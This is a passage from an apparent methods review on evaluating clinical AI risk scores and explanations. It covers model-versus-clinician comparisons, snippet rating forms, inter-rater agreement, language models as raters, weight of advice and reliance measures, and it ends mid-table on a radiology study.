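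Verma and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.77 for the model and 0.64 for the clinicians, but this comparison unfairly favors the model because the clinicians answered only yes or no. The AUROC of a yes-or-no answer is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, whereas the model's AUROC reflects how well it ranks patients across its whole range of scores. If the model's output is also reduced to yes or no at its alert threshold, its AUROC is only about 0.61.

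The F1 score avoids this problem by combining sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who deteriorate. The model and the clinicians scored nearly the same, at 0.32 and 0.33. The model was more accurate for transfers to intensive care but not for deaths. Residents scored 0.38, attending physicians 0.37 and nurses 0.27.

Flagging every patient whom either the clinician or the model flagged would have caught 49% of the deaths and transfers, compared with 33% for clinicians alone and 25% for the model alone. About one in three flagged patients deteriorated, which met the ward staff's limit of two false alarms for each true one. The clinicians never saw the score, so this calculation from combined predictions doesn't show whether they would have taken it into account.

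### Intensive care

In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, the model's predictions alone were more accurate than those of clinicians who answered yes or no from a file. One of the outcomes was invasive mechanical ventilation within 24 hours, which the model predicted with an AUROC of 0.97. But more than half of the samples in the dataset already included invasive ventilation, and it's easy to predict that a patient on a ventilator will still be on one the next day. Testing only patients who were breathing without a ventilator would be more informative.

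In *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, Burger, Pasquier and colleagues also describe early results in which models predicted imminent circulatory and respiratory failure better than intensive care clinicians did. The researchers expect the models to complement clinicians' judgment.

Herscher, a hospital physician, summarises a 2017 study in which intensive care doctors and nurses predicted patients' outcomes without a model. The doctors' predictions of death within six months had a likelihood ratio of 5.91, meaning they predicted death about six times as often for patients who died as for those who survived. Doctors and nurses predicted death better than they predicted patients' later mental abilities, and their predictions were most accurate when they were very confident.

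Asking clinicians how confident they are in each estimate helps test whether confident clinicians are usually right when they disagree with the model. If they are, a hospital should be wary of software that pushes them to change their minds.

### What clinicians know that the record lacks

On the Toronto wards, clinicians flagged about 14 patients who later deteriorated and whom the model had missed. This may be partly because they used a lower threshold, since they flagged nearly twice as many patients as the model did. They may also have used information that the model lacked. Its inputs were demographic data, laboratory results and vital signs, which leave out what patients said and how they looked. Clinicians also help decide who goes to intensive care, which makes those transfers easier for them to predict.

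This knowledge may include a patient's mental state and social circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues found that the Ontario nurses caught a larger share of admissions among patients with confusion, altered consciousness or bizarre behaviour, and among those with social or welfare concerns. A nurse can see that an elderly man is bewildered and has nobody to take him home, even if his vital signs look normal.

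Some of what clinicians know reaches the hospital's computers in other ways. Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues trained models on pager messages between clinicians because formal documentation is often late or inconsistent (*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, 2026). Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues added signs of nurses' concern to a model's usual clinical inputs (*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, 2026).

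A model's risk score can partly reflect the judgment of the clinicians it is being compared with. In the New York comparison, the model's inputs included the nurse's triage notes and the urgency level assigned at triage, which was one of its strongest predictors. Adding the nurse's yes-or-no prediction of admission didn't improve the model's accuracy, which went from 86.7% to 86.2%. Nover and colleagues concluded that the nurses' predictions added no value, but the model's inputs probably already included much of what the nurses had noticed. The way they combined the predictions may also have affected the result. They predicted admission if more than half the votes favoured it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, both had to predict admission, so the nurse could overrule an admission the model predicted but couldn't add one.

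Laboratory tests cause a similar problem, because doctors order them when they suspect something. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a sepsis model that used only data available at triage. Its developers left out tests done after the first evaluation for this reason. Removing such inputs makes the model's own contribution clearer, though it may lower accuracy.

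In tests on past records, clinicians lose the advantage of seeing the patient. In *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, four physicians used a simulated electronic record to predict deaths among 100 patients with sepsis. Giving the clinician and the model similar evidence is a fair way to test which makes better use of a record, but it doesn't show which would do better at the bedside. To find out how much seeing the patient helps, researchers could ask two clinicians for an estimate at the same moment, one who is treating the patient and one who sees only the record.

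### Better prognoses, same decisions

Even a clear improvement in clinicians' estimates may not change what they do for patients. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave 51 American oncologists three vignettes of patients with advanced lung cancer. For each, the oncologists estimated life expectancy in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss plans for future care. They then read a one-sentence prediction from an algorithm and answered again.

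The prediction came in three forms, in random order. One was absolute ("18 to 24 months"), one was relative (an intermediate prognosis compared with the oncologist's other patients), and one gave both. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of a figure based on a published prognostic index.

| What the oncologist had seen | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 54.9% |
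| Relative prediction only | 56.8% |
| Absolute prediction only | 82.3% |
| Both | 88.2% |

Overall, accuracy rose by 20.9 percentage points. The absolute prediction helped a great deal while the relative one hardly helped, though Parikh and colleagues regard this comparison between formats as exploratory.

These gains are weak evidence about a real model, because the algorithm was imaginary and the researchers centred its absolute predictions on the reference figures used to judge accuracy. For the patient with a reference figure of 21 months, any estimate from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, so an oncologist could succeed by copying any number from the range on the screen. The relative prediction contained no number to copy, but it might have done better if the task had been to decide which patients to see first. About one in seven estimates was still inaccurate after oncologists had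 seen a correct range.

The oncologists changed only about 1% of their recommendations for each kind of care, two of 153 about planning and one of 153 about palliative care. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have stuck to their first decisions, or that the new estimates didn't cross the threshold at which they would act differently.

The choice of decisions is another possible explanation. Guidelines recommended both planning and palliative care for all three patients, whatever their prognosis. For the patient with the poorest outlook, 98.0% of the oncologists had already recommended planning and 94.1% palliative care, so a prediction could barely raise either figure. For the patient with the best outlook, only 43.1% had recommended palliative care, but being told that she would probably live for about three years gave the others no reason to change their minds. To find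 out whether a score changes care, researchers need to study a decision that should depend on the risk, such as whether to move a patient to intensive care tonight.

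## Rating explanation snippets

Comparing estimates shows how good a risk score is, but not whether the snippets beside it are useful. Researchers usually assess that by asking clinicians to grade each snippet. Grades are easy to collect, but they depend heavily on the questions on the form and which snippets the clinicians see.

### The rating form

| | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
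| 1 | Did you come across this in your first reading? | Yes; no; not sure |
| 2 | Does it make the condition more or less likely? (asked for each condition) | More; less; no effect |
| 3 | How useful is it for judging the condition? (asked for each condition) | Irrelevant; weakly related; useful; very useful |
| 4 | What would you do next because of it? | Nothing; reopen the notes; order a test; change treatment |
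| 5 | Does the source note support it? | Yes; partly; no; it was true earlier but no longer is |

The first answer depends on memory, which can be wrong. Clinicians in the intensive care study thought they had already seen most of the false snippets. Software logs can at least show whether the source note was ever open on the screen.

If clinicians aren't asked which direction a snippet points, their grade can count in the model's favour even when they disagree with the model. For the invented pneumonia patient, a model might treat the X-ray line about haziness as evidence for pneumonia, while a doctor might rate the same line very useful because it favours fluid overload. McInerney and colleagues showed clinicians each snippet's effect on the risk and asked whether that effect matched their intuition. Asking for the direction before showing the model's answer is safer, for the same reason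 that researchers hide the risk score.

Clinicians should grade usefulness separately for each condition, because a weak heart is good evidence for pulmonary oedema but poor evidence for pneumonia. McInerney and colleagues did this but then counted only each snippet's highest grade, so a snippet counted as useful if it was useful for any one of the three conditions. Researchers should also report the results for each condition.

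The question about the next step helps distinguish snippets that might change care from those that are merely interesting. The answers only show what clinicians intend to do, but a snippet is worth re-examining if clinicians call it useful yet would do nothing in response.

Clinicians rate usefulness first and check the source last, because once they know a snippet is false, they won't grade it as they would on the ward. This order shows how convincing the false snippets are. With three conditions, the form has nine questions per snippet, so the software should skip any that no longer apply.

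### Choosing what clinicians see

The right order for the snippets depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers comparing sorting methods have to keep each method's own order. If they want to learn which kinds of snippet are useful, they should shuffle them, because clinicians may grade a snippet more generously after two irrelevant ones or lose patience by the eighth. On the ward, it makes sense to start with the snippets that affect the score most. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of health professionals' views, found that they prefer explanations in that order.

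McInerney and colleagues let clinicians stop after two snippets, and the clinicians looked at 3.2 on average. Letting them stop early is realistic, but it can distort the comparison between methods. Suppose that, on average, 50% of a method's first two snippets are useful and 20% of its next three are. A clinician who stops after two will find 50% useful, and one who reads all five will find 32% useful. Researchers can avoid this by having everyone grade the same number of snippets, say five, and noting where each clinician would have stopped.

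Near-duplicate snippets can also distort the comparison. If every copy counts, a method gets extra credit for repeating a useful finding. McInerney and colleagues left 21 near-duplicates out of their results, about one in nine of the snippets shown, but this ignores the time clinicians waste reading them. A better rule is to count the first copy at its grade and every later copy as not useful.

The share of useful snippets means little without a baseline. Comparing against random snippets from the same record tests whether sorting helps at all. The most recent snippets are a harder test, because a hurried clinician would probably read the latest notes anyway. Sorting by the language model's confidence takes almost no extra work, so a more elaborate method should beat it. McInerney and colleagues mention random and most-recent order as natural comparisons but tested only sorting by confidence,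 so their study can't show whether it is better than showing the latest snippets.

The test cases should also be new to the developers. McInerney and colleagues changed their model after a first round of ratings and discarded all the patients from that round.

### Radiologists grading retrieved evidence

The intensive care study took its prompts and much of its rating scale from earlier work with radiologists. In *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023) had three radiologists grade snippets about patients who had had brain scans. The radiologists imagined they had seen the scan and suspected a particular condition. They first checked whether the note supported the snippet and, if it did, graded the snippet's relevance.

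Each grade came with an example. Recent brain surgery in a patient taking blood thinners was very useful evidence for bleeding inside the skull. A motorcycle accident was only weakly related to air inside the skull, since it only makes a head injury more likely. An extra grade, "partially useful", covered snippets that mixed relevant and irrelevant findings.

The snippets came from two language models and from an older search method, which returned the 20 sentences most similar to a list of risk factors. The table shows the share of snippets the radiologists found useful across 16 combinations of patient and condition.

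| Source of the snippets | MIMIC-III records | Boston hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 47.7% | 59.0% |
| Flan-T5 | 41.5% | 48.4% |
| Sentence search | 34.4% | 39.7% |

The radiologists found the language models' snippets more concise, but they preferred the older sentence search in three cases. In one of these, the suspected condition was demyelination, a loss of the insulation around nerve fibres. The sentence search returned lines from a pathology report indicating that the patient had a brain tumour instead. The prompts for the language models asked only for evidence in favour of the suspected condition, so they were badly suited to finding evidence of a different one.

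To save the radiologists' time, Ahsan and colleagues left out any condition with more than 20 snippets. The results therefore don't cover the longest lists, where a clinician most needs good sorting.

### Measuring agreement between clinicians

If two clinicians grade the same snippet differently, the grade may reflect the clinician more than the snippet. Fleiss' kappa measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

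$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of rater pairs that gave the same grade, averaged over the snippets. $\bar P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, the sum of the squared shares of each grade. In this invented example, three clinicians grade five snippets as useful or not useful.

| Snippet | Clinicians who say "useful" | Pairs who agree |
|---|---|---|
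| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| E | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Eleven of the 15 pairs agree, so $\bar P$ is 0.73. Six of the 15 grades are "useful" and nine are not, so $\bar P_e$ is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.44, which most researchers would call moderate.

When one grade is rare, kappa can be low even if raters mostly agree. Suppose one clinician rated snippet A useful, another rated snippet B useful, and all other ratings were "not useful". Eleven of the 15 pairs would still agree, but chance agreement would rise to 0.77 and kappa would fall to −0.15. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to rate clinical answers with few experts, instead uses Randolph's kappa, which treats every grade as equally likely by chance. Randolph's kappa is 0.47 in both examples. Researchers should report the raw agreement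 alongside whichever kappa they choose.

McInerney and colleagues could not calculate kappa for usefulness, because no two clinicians graded the same case with the same method. Two methods could have produced the same snippet by chance, but the researchers report no such overlap. For the eight diagnosis labels that all four clinicians checked, kappa was 0.86 when they chose only between correct and incorrect, but 0.68 when they also had to say whether a correct label came at the right time. Finer scales usually produce less agreement, which is a reason to check whether a form needs four grades or only two.

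Ahsan and colleagues found an average Cohen's kappa (the version of kappa for two raters) of 0.68 between pairs of radiologists. This is fairly good agreement, but it comes from 10 snippets about one patient and one condition.

A practical design gives all the clinicians a shared set of snippets and divides the rest among them. The researchers behind *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) had five reviewers all rate the same 30 answers. They calculated the reliability of a single reviewer and of the average of all five, which can differ greatly. If $r$ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

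$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.4, the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.77. Clinicians who often disagree can therefore still produce a usable ranking of snippets if enough of them grade each one.

### Re-analysing the intensive care ratings

The four clinicians in the intensive care study graded 20 of 53 snippets from the researchers' method as useful, and 10 of 55 from confidence sorting. The first three steps below treat every grade as independent, and the last two allow for several snippets coming from the same case.

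1. The shares are 37.7% and 18.2%, a difference of about 19.5 percentage points.
2. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.377 \times 0.623}{53} + \frac{0.182 \times 0.818}{55}} = 0.0845$$

3. The 95% interval is 19.5 ± 1.96 × 8.45, or about 3 to 36 points. Since it excludes zero, the researchers' method appears to be better.
4. The 108 snippets came from 39 readings, about 2.8 each. Grades from one reading tend to resemble each other, because some records contain more useful evidence and some clinicians are stricter. If the correlation is 0.3, the multiplier used earlier for answers from the same clinician is 1 + (2.8 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.54.
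5. The standard error grows by the square root of 1.54, to 10.5 points, and the interval widens to about −1 to 40.

The 0.3 is an assumption, since McInerney and colleagues did not publish the grades for each case. But the interval would include zero at any correlation above about 0.2.

The totals also give more weight to clinicians who graded more snippets. Clinician 1, the strictest, graded 20 of the 55 snippets from confidence sorting but 13 of the 53 from the researchers' method. If each clinician counts equally, the difference shrinks to 13.6 points, with an interval of about −5 to 32 even before any correction for clustering. The researchers' method's advantage over raw sentences (20 of 53 against 13 of 56) is similarly uncertain, at 14.5 points with an interval of about −3 to 32.

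The researchers' method is still more likely to be better than worse. A new study would need about 79 independent grades per method to have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of 19.5 points. Multiplying by 1.54 gives about 121 grades, or 43 readings per method at 2.8 snippets each. If different clinicians read the same cases with each method, 43 cases would be enough. The new study would have about twice as many readings as the original and take clinicians about nine hours in total, assuming three minutes to read each record and three to grade the snippets.

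Small studies that find a difference tend to exaggerate it, so it would be safer to plan for a smaller difference. If the true shares were 38% and 28%, the study would need about 190 readings per method. Adding cases also wouldn't make up for having only four clinicians. Clinician 2 liked confidence sorting much more than the others did, and only adding clinicians would show how common that view is.

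### Language models as raters

Because experts' time is scarce, Ahsan and colleagues also tried using a language model as a rater, choosing Mistral-Instruct, which was also one of the models being rated. They report that the radiologists' work took about nine hours in one part of their paper and about 16 in another. Mistral-Instruct listed the findings in each snippet, checked each against the note, and assessed whether each finding was a valid sign of the condition or risk factor for it.

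The rating model's verdicts on the language models' snippets matched the radiologists' fairly well, with F1 scores of 74 to 81 out of 100. It recognised about 14 of 18 false snippets (calculated from the published percentages). When weakly related snippets counted as not useful, the F1 scores fell by 2 to 15 points. The model was therefore less reliable at telling useful evidence from weak evidence, the task a clinician with three minutes most needs help with.

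The model's errors had a larger effect when the same finding recurred across notes. It misjudged one risk factor that appeared in many notes, which lowered the correlation with the radiologists' grades for Flan-T5's Boston snippets to 0.38. The correlation was 0.82 when that risk factor was excluded.

Both models are now obsolete, but using language models as raters has become common. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 such studies: seven from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Where researchers compared the models with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks. The models can rate longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and the output of related models more highly, and may do the same for whichever answer comes first. Only eight of the 134 studies used calibration procedures, such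 as swapping the order of the answers.

Newer models still have these problems. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared pairs of AI answers to real clinical questions, and language models then made the same comparisons. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best but not about the rest of the ranking. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its ratings correlated at −0.20 with the specialists'. Combining several models gave a correlation of −0.07.

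The combined ratings were much better in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026). Their correlation with an expert panel's scores for diagnoses was 0.68, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel. The second panel's figure is less certain because it scored 30 cases, while the models scored 300. The comparison is still useful, because a language model can't be expected to agree with clinicians more than they agree with each other. *MedHELM* (2025) uses agreement between clinicians as the baseline for this reason.

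In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four language models all rated more leniently than the stricter of two clinicians, and using more models didn't make the ratings more valid. The two clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), partly because one answer was much more common than the other.

High agreement can also be uninformative. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), clinicians and language models agreed on all 30 checks for invented content, but every check was a pass, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have caught a false statement.

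*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a language model separately on each criterion, citing work in which the best of five models matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria. The source check is the best candidate for automation on the rating form, if clinicians verify a sample that includes some false snippets. A language model can't answer the first and fourth questions, because they are about what this clinician has read and would do.

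### Preference surveys

In other studies, clinicians say which type of explanation they prefer. For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues surveyed 10 doctors at a hospital in Pavia. Each doctor reviewed 10 real COVID-19 cases, each with a prediction of whether the patient needed to be in hospital. The doctors compared SHAP values, if-then rules from AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, which is a second model meant to be understandable without a separate explanation. They rated whether each one was easy to understand and whether it helped them decide.

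SHAP was the favourite overall, chosen by 72% of the infectious disease specialists but only 44% of the emergency doctors, 36% of whom preferred the rules. The two doctors who talked through their reasoning spent an average of 17 seconds on SHAP and more than 30 on the rules.

The two doctors in each pair rated the same patients, so Bergomi and colleagues could measure agreement using a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. No pair reached 0.4 for any of the three explanations, so the survey is better evidence about these 10 doctors' preferences than about the explanations.

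The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the patients so that half the predictions were wrong. The doctors must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, even if they accepted all 50 correct ones. They never judged the patients unaided, so it isn't clear how many would have made the same mistakes alone. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and many of these patients may have been borderline.

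A larger survey in 2026 asked 206 clinicians about three displays for a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will soon need a breathing tube. About 55% preferred a heatmap that showed the patient's measurements over several hours together with their effect on the score. Another 30% chose a force plot, which shows which inputs raise or lower the score, and 15% chose a bar chart. But the clinicians understood the heatmap least well, answering 76% of comprehension questions correctly with it, compared with 92% for the force plot and 90% for the bar chart.

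Interviews help explain such preferences. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart specialists and other professionals three explanations of one patient's risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked SHAP first. They liked its colours and bars, and 10 of the 15 commented that the explanation agreed with their clinical reasoning. One said that the blood marker at the top "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Nine also thought they could learn something about the prediction's accuracy from SHAP, though SHAP's shares add up to the score whether the prediction is right or wrong.

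### What a good rating leaves open

An explanation is plausible if it matches clinical expectations, but clinicians can't tell from the screen whether it is faithful to the model. Engineers can test faithfulness without clinicians by removing an input or snippet and checking whether the score changes by the amount shown. Bergomi and colleagues checked whether each explanation led to the same prediction as the model, which SHAP did for all 50 patients and the rules did for 48. This is a weaker test because an explanation can pass it while giving the wrong reasons.

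A good rating also doesn't show that an explanation improves decisions, since the clinician may already have known the finding or the snippet may be false. In an eye-tracking study of AI advice, Nagendran and Festor found that physicians' self-reports were a poor guide to how they interacted with the AI. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.6 and 4.6, but the researchers warn against taking this as evidence of clinical benefit.

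Poor ratings are more conclusive, because a snippet that several clinicians consider irrelevant takes time to read and is unlikely to help anyone. Developers can remove it without a larger study. They can also use ratings to learn where the good snippets come from. In the intensive care study, the most useful ones seemed to come from the three queries that named the conditions directly, and only a few of the risk factors added anything. The source check can find false snippets before the software is used in patient care.

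*Clinical XAI*, a review of 97 studies, treats expert review as part of the minimum standard and tests of whether explanations affect decisions as the next step. Only a minority of the studies had involved clinicians in validation. Tests of decisions need many more clinicians than ratings do, so ratings are a sensible way to choose the one or two explanation methods to test.

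## Measuring whether the output changes the judgment for the better

Ratings can't show whether an explanation improved a clinician's judgment, so researchers also have to measure how much the AI output changed that judgment and whether the change was for the better.

### Asking clinicians whether they changed their minds

The difference between judgments made with and without the output measures its influence, and doesn't depend on clinicians' insight into their own reasoning. Asking clinicians whether the output changed their minds is the quickest test, but they may not notice a small shift, or may prefer to think that they reached the conclusion themselves.

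Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) collected both kinds of evidence in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 patients, some without advice and the others with one of three kinds of advice. The explanation was a simple display of the inputs that most influenced the AI's recommendation.

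| What the doctor saw | Shift in fluid, ml per hour | Shift in vasopressor, µg/kg/min | Seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 83 |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| The AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| The AI's doses and an explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

Seeing the AI's doses clearly shifted what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation did not increase the shift. The shift is the average distance, up or down, from what doctors without advice prescribed for the same patients. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, but those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely, so a survey would have been a poor way to measure influence on prescribing.

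The shifts don't show whether the prescriptions improved, because there is no agreed best dose for such patients. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* has the same limitation. In this bedside simulation, physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing an AI's suggestion, but that count doesn't separate changes for the better from changes for the worse.

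Self-reports matched changes in accuracy more closely in Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues' *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They worked alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the AI's training data. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped tended to be those whose errors had shrunk. But this association comes from ten people and was one of many the researchers tested. Nothing they knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit.

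Confidence is also self-reported, and it can rise without accuracy improving. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* that junior clinicians chose insulin doses more accurately with an AI system that included explanations. Senior clinicians also became more confident, as the junior clinicians did, but their accuracy barely changed.

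### Weight of advice

When clinicians give their estimates as percentages, researchers can measure how far the score moved them:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{score} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a doctor puts the risk of pneumonia at 20%, sees a score of 60% and revises her estimate to 40%. The weight of advice is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the score. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. The formula sometimes gives strange results.

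| First estimate | Score | Final estimate | Weight | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 70% | Undefined | The formula divides by zero |
| 58% | 60% | 62% | 2 | A trivial change gets a huge weight |
| 20% | 60% | 80% | 1.5 | She went past the score, perhaps because the explanation persuaded her more than the number did |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | −0.25 | She moved away from the score |

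Nicolson and colleagues left out images for which the clinician's first estimate was within a week of the AI's. This removes the absurd values but also hides any changes in cases where the clinician and the AI already agree. Researchers who exclude cases should say how many they excluded and report the changes in those cases separately.

Doctors who use the scores very differently can have the same average weight. A doctor who always moves halfway to the score and one who adopts half the scores and ignores the rest both average 0.5. The weight also depends on the scale. If a doctor raises a risk estimate from 1% to 10% after seeing a score of 50%, the weight is 0.18 in percentage points but 0.52 in log-odds.

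A high weight of advice is good only if the advice is good. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), clinicians saw an AI's result alone, with a SHAP plot, or with both the plot and a clinical interpretation, in an order that varied between clinicians. The table shows the mean weight of advice.

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
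|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Faculty and residents followed the AI much more closely when they had the clinical interpretation, while the differences among fellows could be due to chance. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability were also associated with acceptance. The interpretation was therefore persuasive, but this is an improvement only if clinicians had been too sceptical. If the faculty had good reasons to give the AI result alone a weight of 0.34, adding the interpretation may have made their judgment worse.

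Researchers can test whether a shift improved a doctor's estimate by comparing the squared errors before and after, which are what the Brier score averages. Suppose a doctor raises her estimate of the chance of pneumonia from 20% to 40%. If the patient has pneumonia, the squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.36. If he doesn't, it rises from 0.04 to 0.16. Over many such patients, the shift lowers the average squared error if more than 30% of them have pneumonia. One patient isn't enough to judge by, because even when 40% is the right estimate, most such patients won't have pneumonia.

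### Counting right and wrong changes

Researchers can count the changes directly when the judgment is a yes-or-no answer or a single diagnosis. In this invented example, a clinician makes 200 judgments before seeing the AI's answer and again afterward.

| Before the clinician saw the AI's answer | Judgments | What she did next | Effect on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 40 | Switched in 24 | +24 |
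| Clinician right, AI wrong | 20 | Held firm in 14 | −6 |
| Both right | 120 | Changed nothing | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | Changed nothing | 0 |

She accepted good advice in 24 of 40 cases (0.6) and resisted bad advice in 14 of 20 (0.7). That was a net gain of 18 right answers, which raised her accuracy from 70% to 79%.

Researchers who study appropriate reliance often call the 0.6 "relative AI reliance" and the 0.7 "relative self-reliance". *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) uses "appropriate AI reliance" for following good advice and "appropriate self-reliance" for overriding flawed advice. Nicolson and colleagues extend the idea to numerical estimates. They count reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards an AI estimate that was closer to the truth than her first one, or did not move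 towards an AI estimate that was further away.

The decision-theoretic criticism of such measures is that they depend on how a choice turned out, although the clinician had to choose without knowing who was right. In the example, the AI was right in 40 of the 60 disagreements. If a clinician could not tell good advice from bad, and both kinds of error did equal harm, her best policy would be to switch to the AI's answer every time. She would gain 40 right answers and lose 20, a net gain of 20 compared with 18 in the example. Yet her rate for resisting bad advice would be zero, and her two rates would average 0.5, which would rank her below the less accurate clinician in the example, whose average was 0.65.

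The result also depends on how much harm each error does, which neither rate takes into account. If giving up a right answer is twice as harmful as keeping a wrong one, switching every time scores 40 − 2 × 20 = 0, while the clinician in the example scores 24 − 2 × 6 = 12.

Researchers can answer much of the criticism by comparing the clinician with simple policies, such as switching at random. She switched in 30 of the 60 disagreements. Switching in 30 at random would have gained about 20 right answers and lost 10, for a net gain of 10. Her net gain was 18, well above that, so she could partly tell good advice from bad. A clinician who does no better than random switching needs help spotting the AI's mistakes, which an explanation should provide. One who can spot them but seldom switches may only need to know how accurate the AI is.

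Counting how many physicians switch to the AI's answer works less well when there are more than two possible answers, because advice can help people who don't follow it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 American critical care physicians on six difficult treatment decisions for which the AI's advice was often poor. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for a less prescriptive form of advice, which suggests that the recommendations helped. Physicians also beat the 31.8% they would have scored by following every recommendation, but they might have done so without seeing the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendations probably prompted physicians to reconsider and improve on them.

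### Three arms

A test of an explanation needs three conditions: no AI, the score alone, and the score with the explanation. If researchers compare only no AI with the score and explanation together, they credit the explanation with whatever the score achieved. Without the no-AI condition, an explanation could look useful when it only undoes some of the harm done by a bad score.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons to look at up to 25 brain scans and decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower grade. For each scan, the surgeons answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a colour map of the regions that had influenced it. The AI was right in 88% of the cases.

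| Condition | Average accuracy | Right changes | Wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 82.5% | – | – |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% | 36 | 8 |
| With the explanation as well | 88.5% | 9 | 4 |

The prediction produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by a further 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). A study without the prediction-only condition would have correctly reported that an AI with explanations raised accuracy by six points, but it would have made the explanations seem more useful than the evidence supports.

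The counts cover 759 judgments. After seeing the AI's prediction, the surgeons corrected 36 of the 94 judgments where they were wrong and the AI was right (0.38). They kept 42 of the 50 where they were right and the AI was wrong (0.84). The net gain was 28 right answers. Switching their answers in the same number of disagreements, chosen at random, would have gained about 13, and following the AI every time would have gained 44. So the surgeons had some ability to spot bad advice before they saw any explanation, but they also rejected much of the good advice.

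(Twenty-eight right answers in 759 is 3.7 percentage points, whereas average accuracy rose by 5.2. Six surgeons dropped out early, three of them after only two cases, and the average gives each of them as much weight as a surgeon who finished all 25.)

Jin and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods and chose the one that best reflected the AI's decision process, which few studies with clinicians have done. The explanation therefore can't have been useless simply because it described the model poorly. Jin and colleagues concluded that the map showed the surgeons which areas the AI had relied on but gave no reasons or clinical features that would help them recognise a wrong prediction.

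The researchers could have missed a small benefit from the explanation, because they had planned the study's size around the effect of the prediction. If the true rates of right and wrong changes after the explanation were 9 and 4 in 759, a study would need about 3,100 judgments for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about four times as many as this study had, before any allowance for clustering.

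### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues used separate groups, so no one had to answer the same case three times. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI, while the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

| Format | Radiologists | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, percentage points (95% interval) |
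|---|---|---|---|
| Plain output | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
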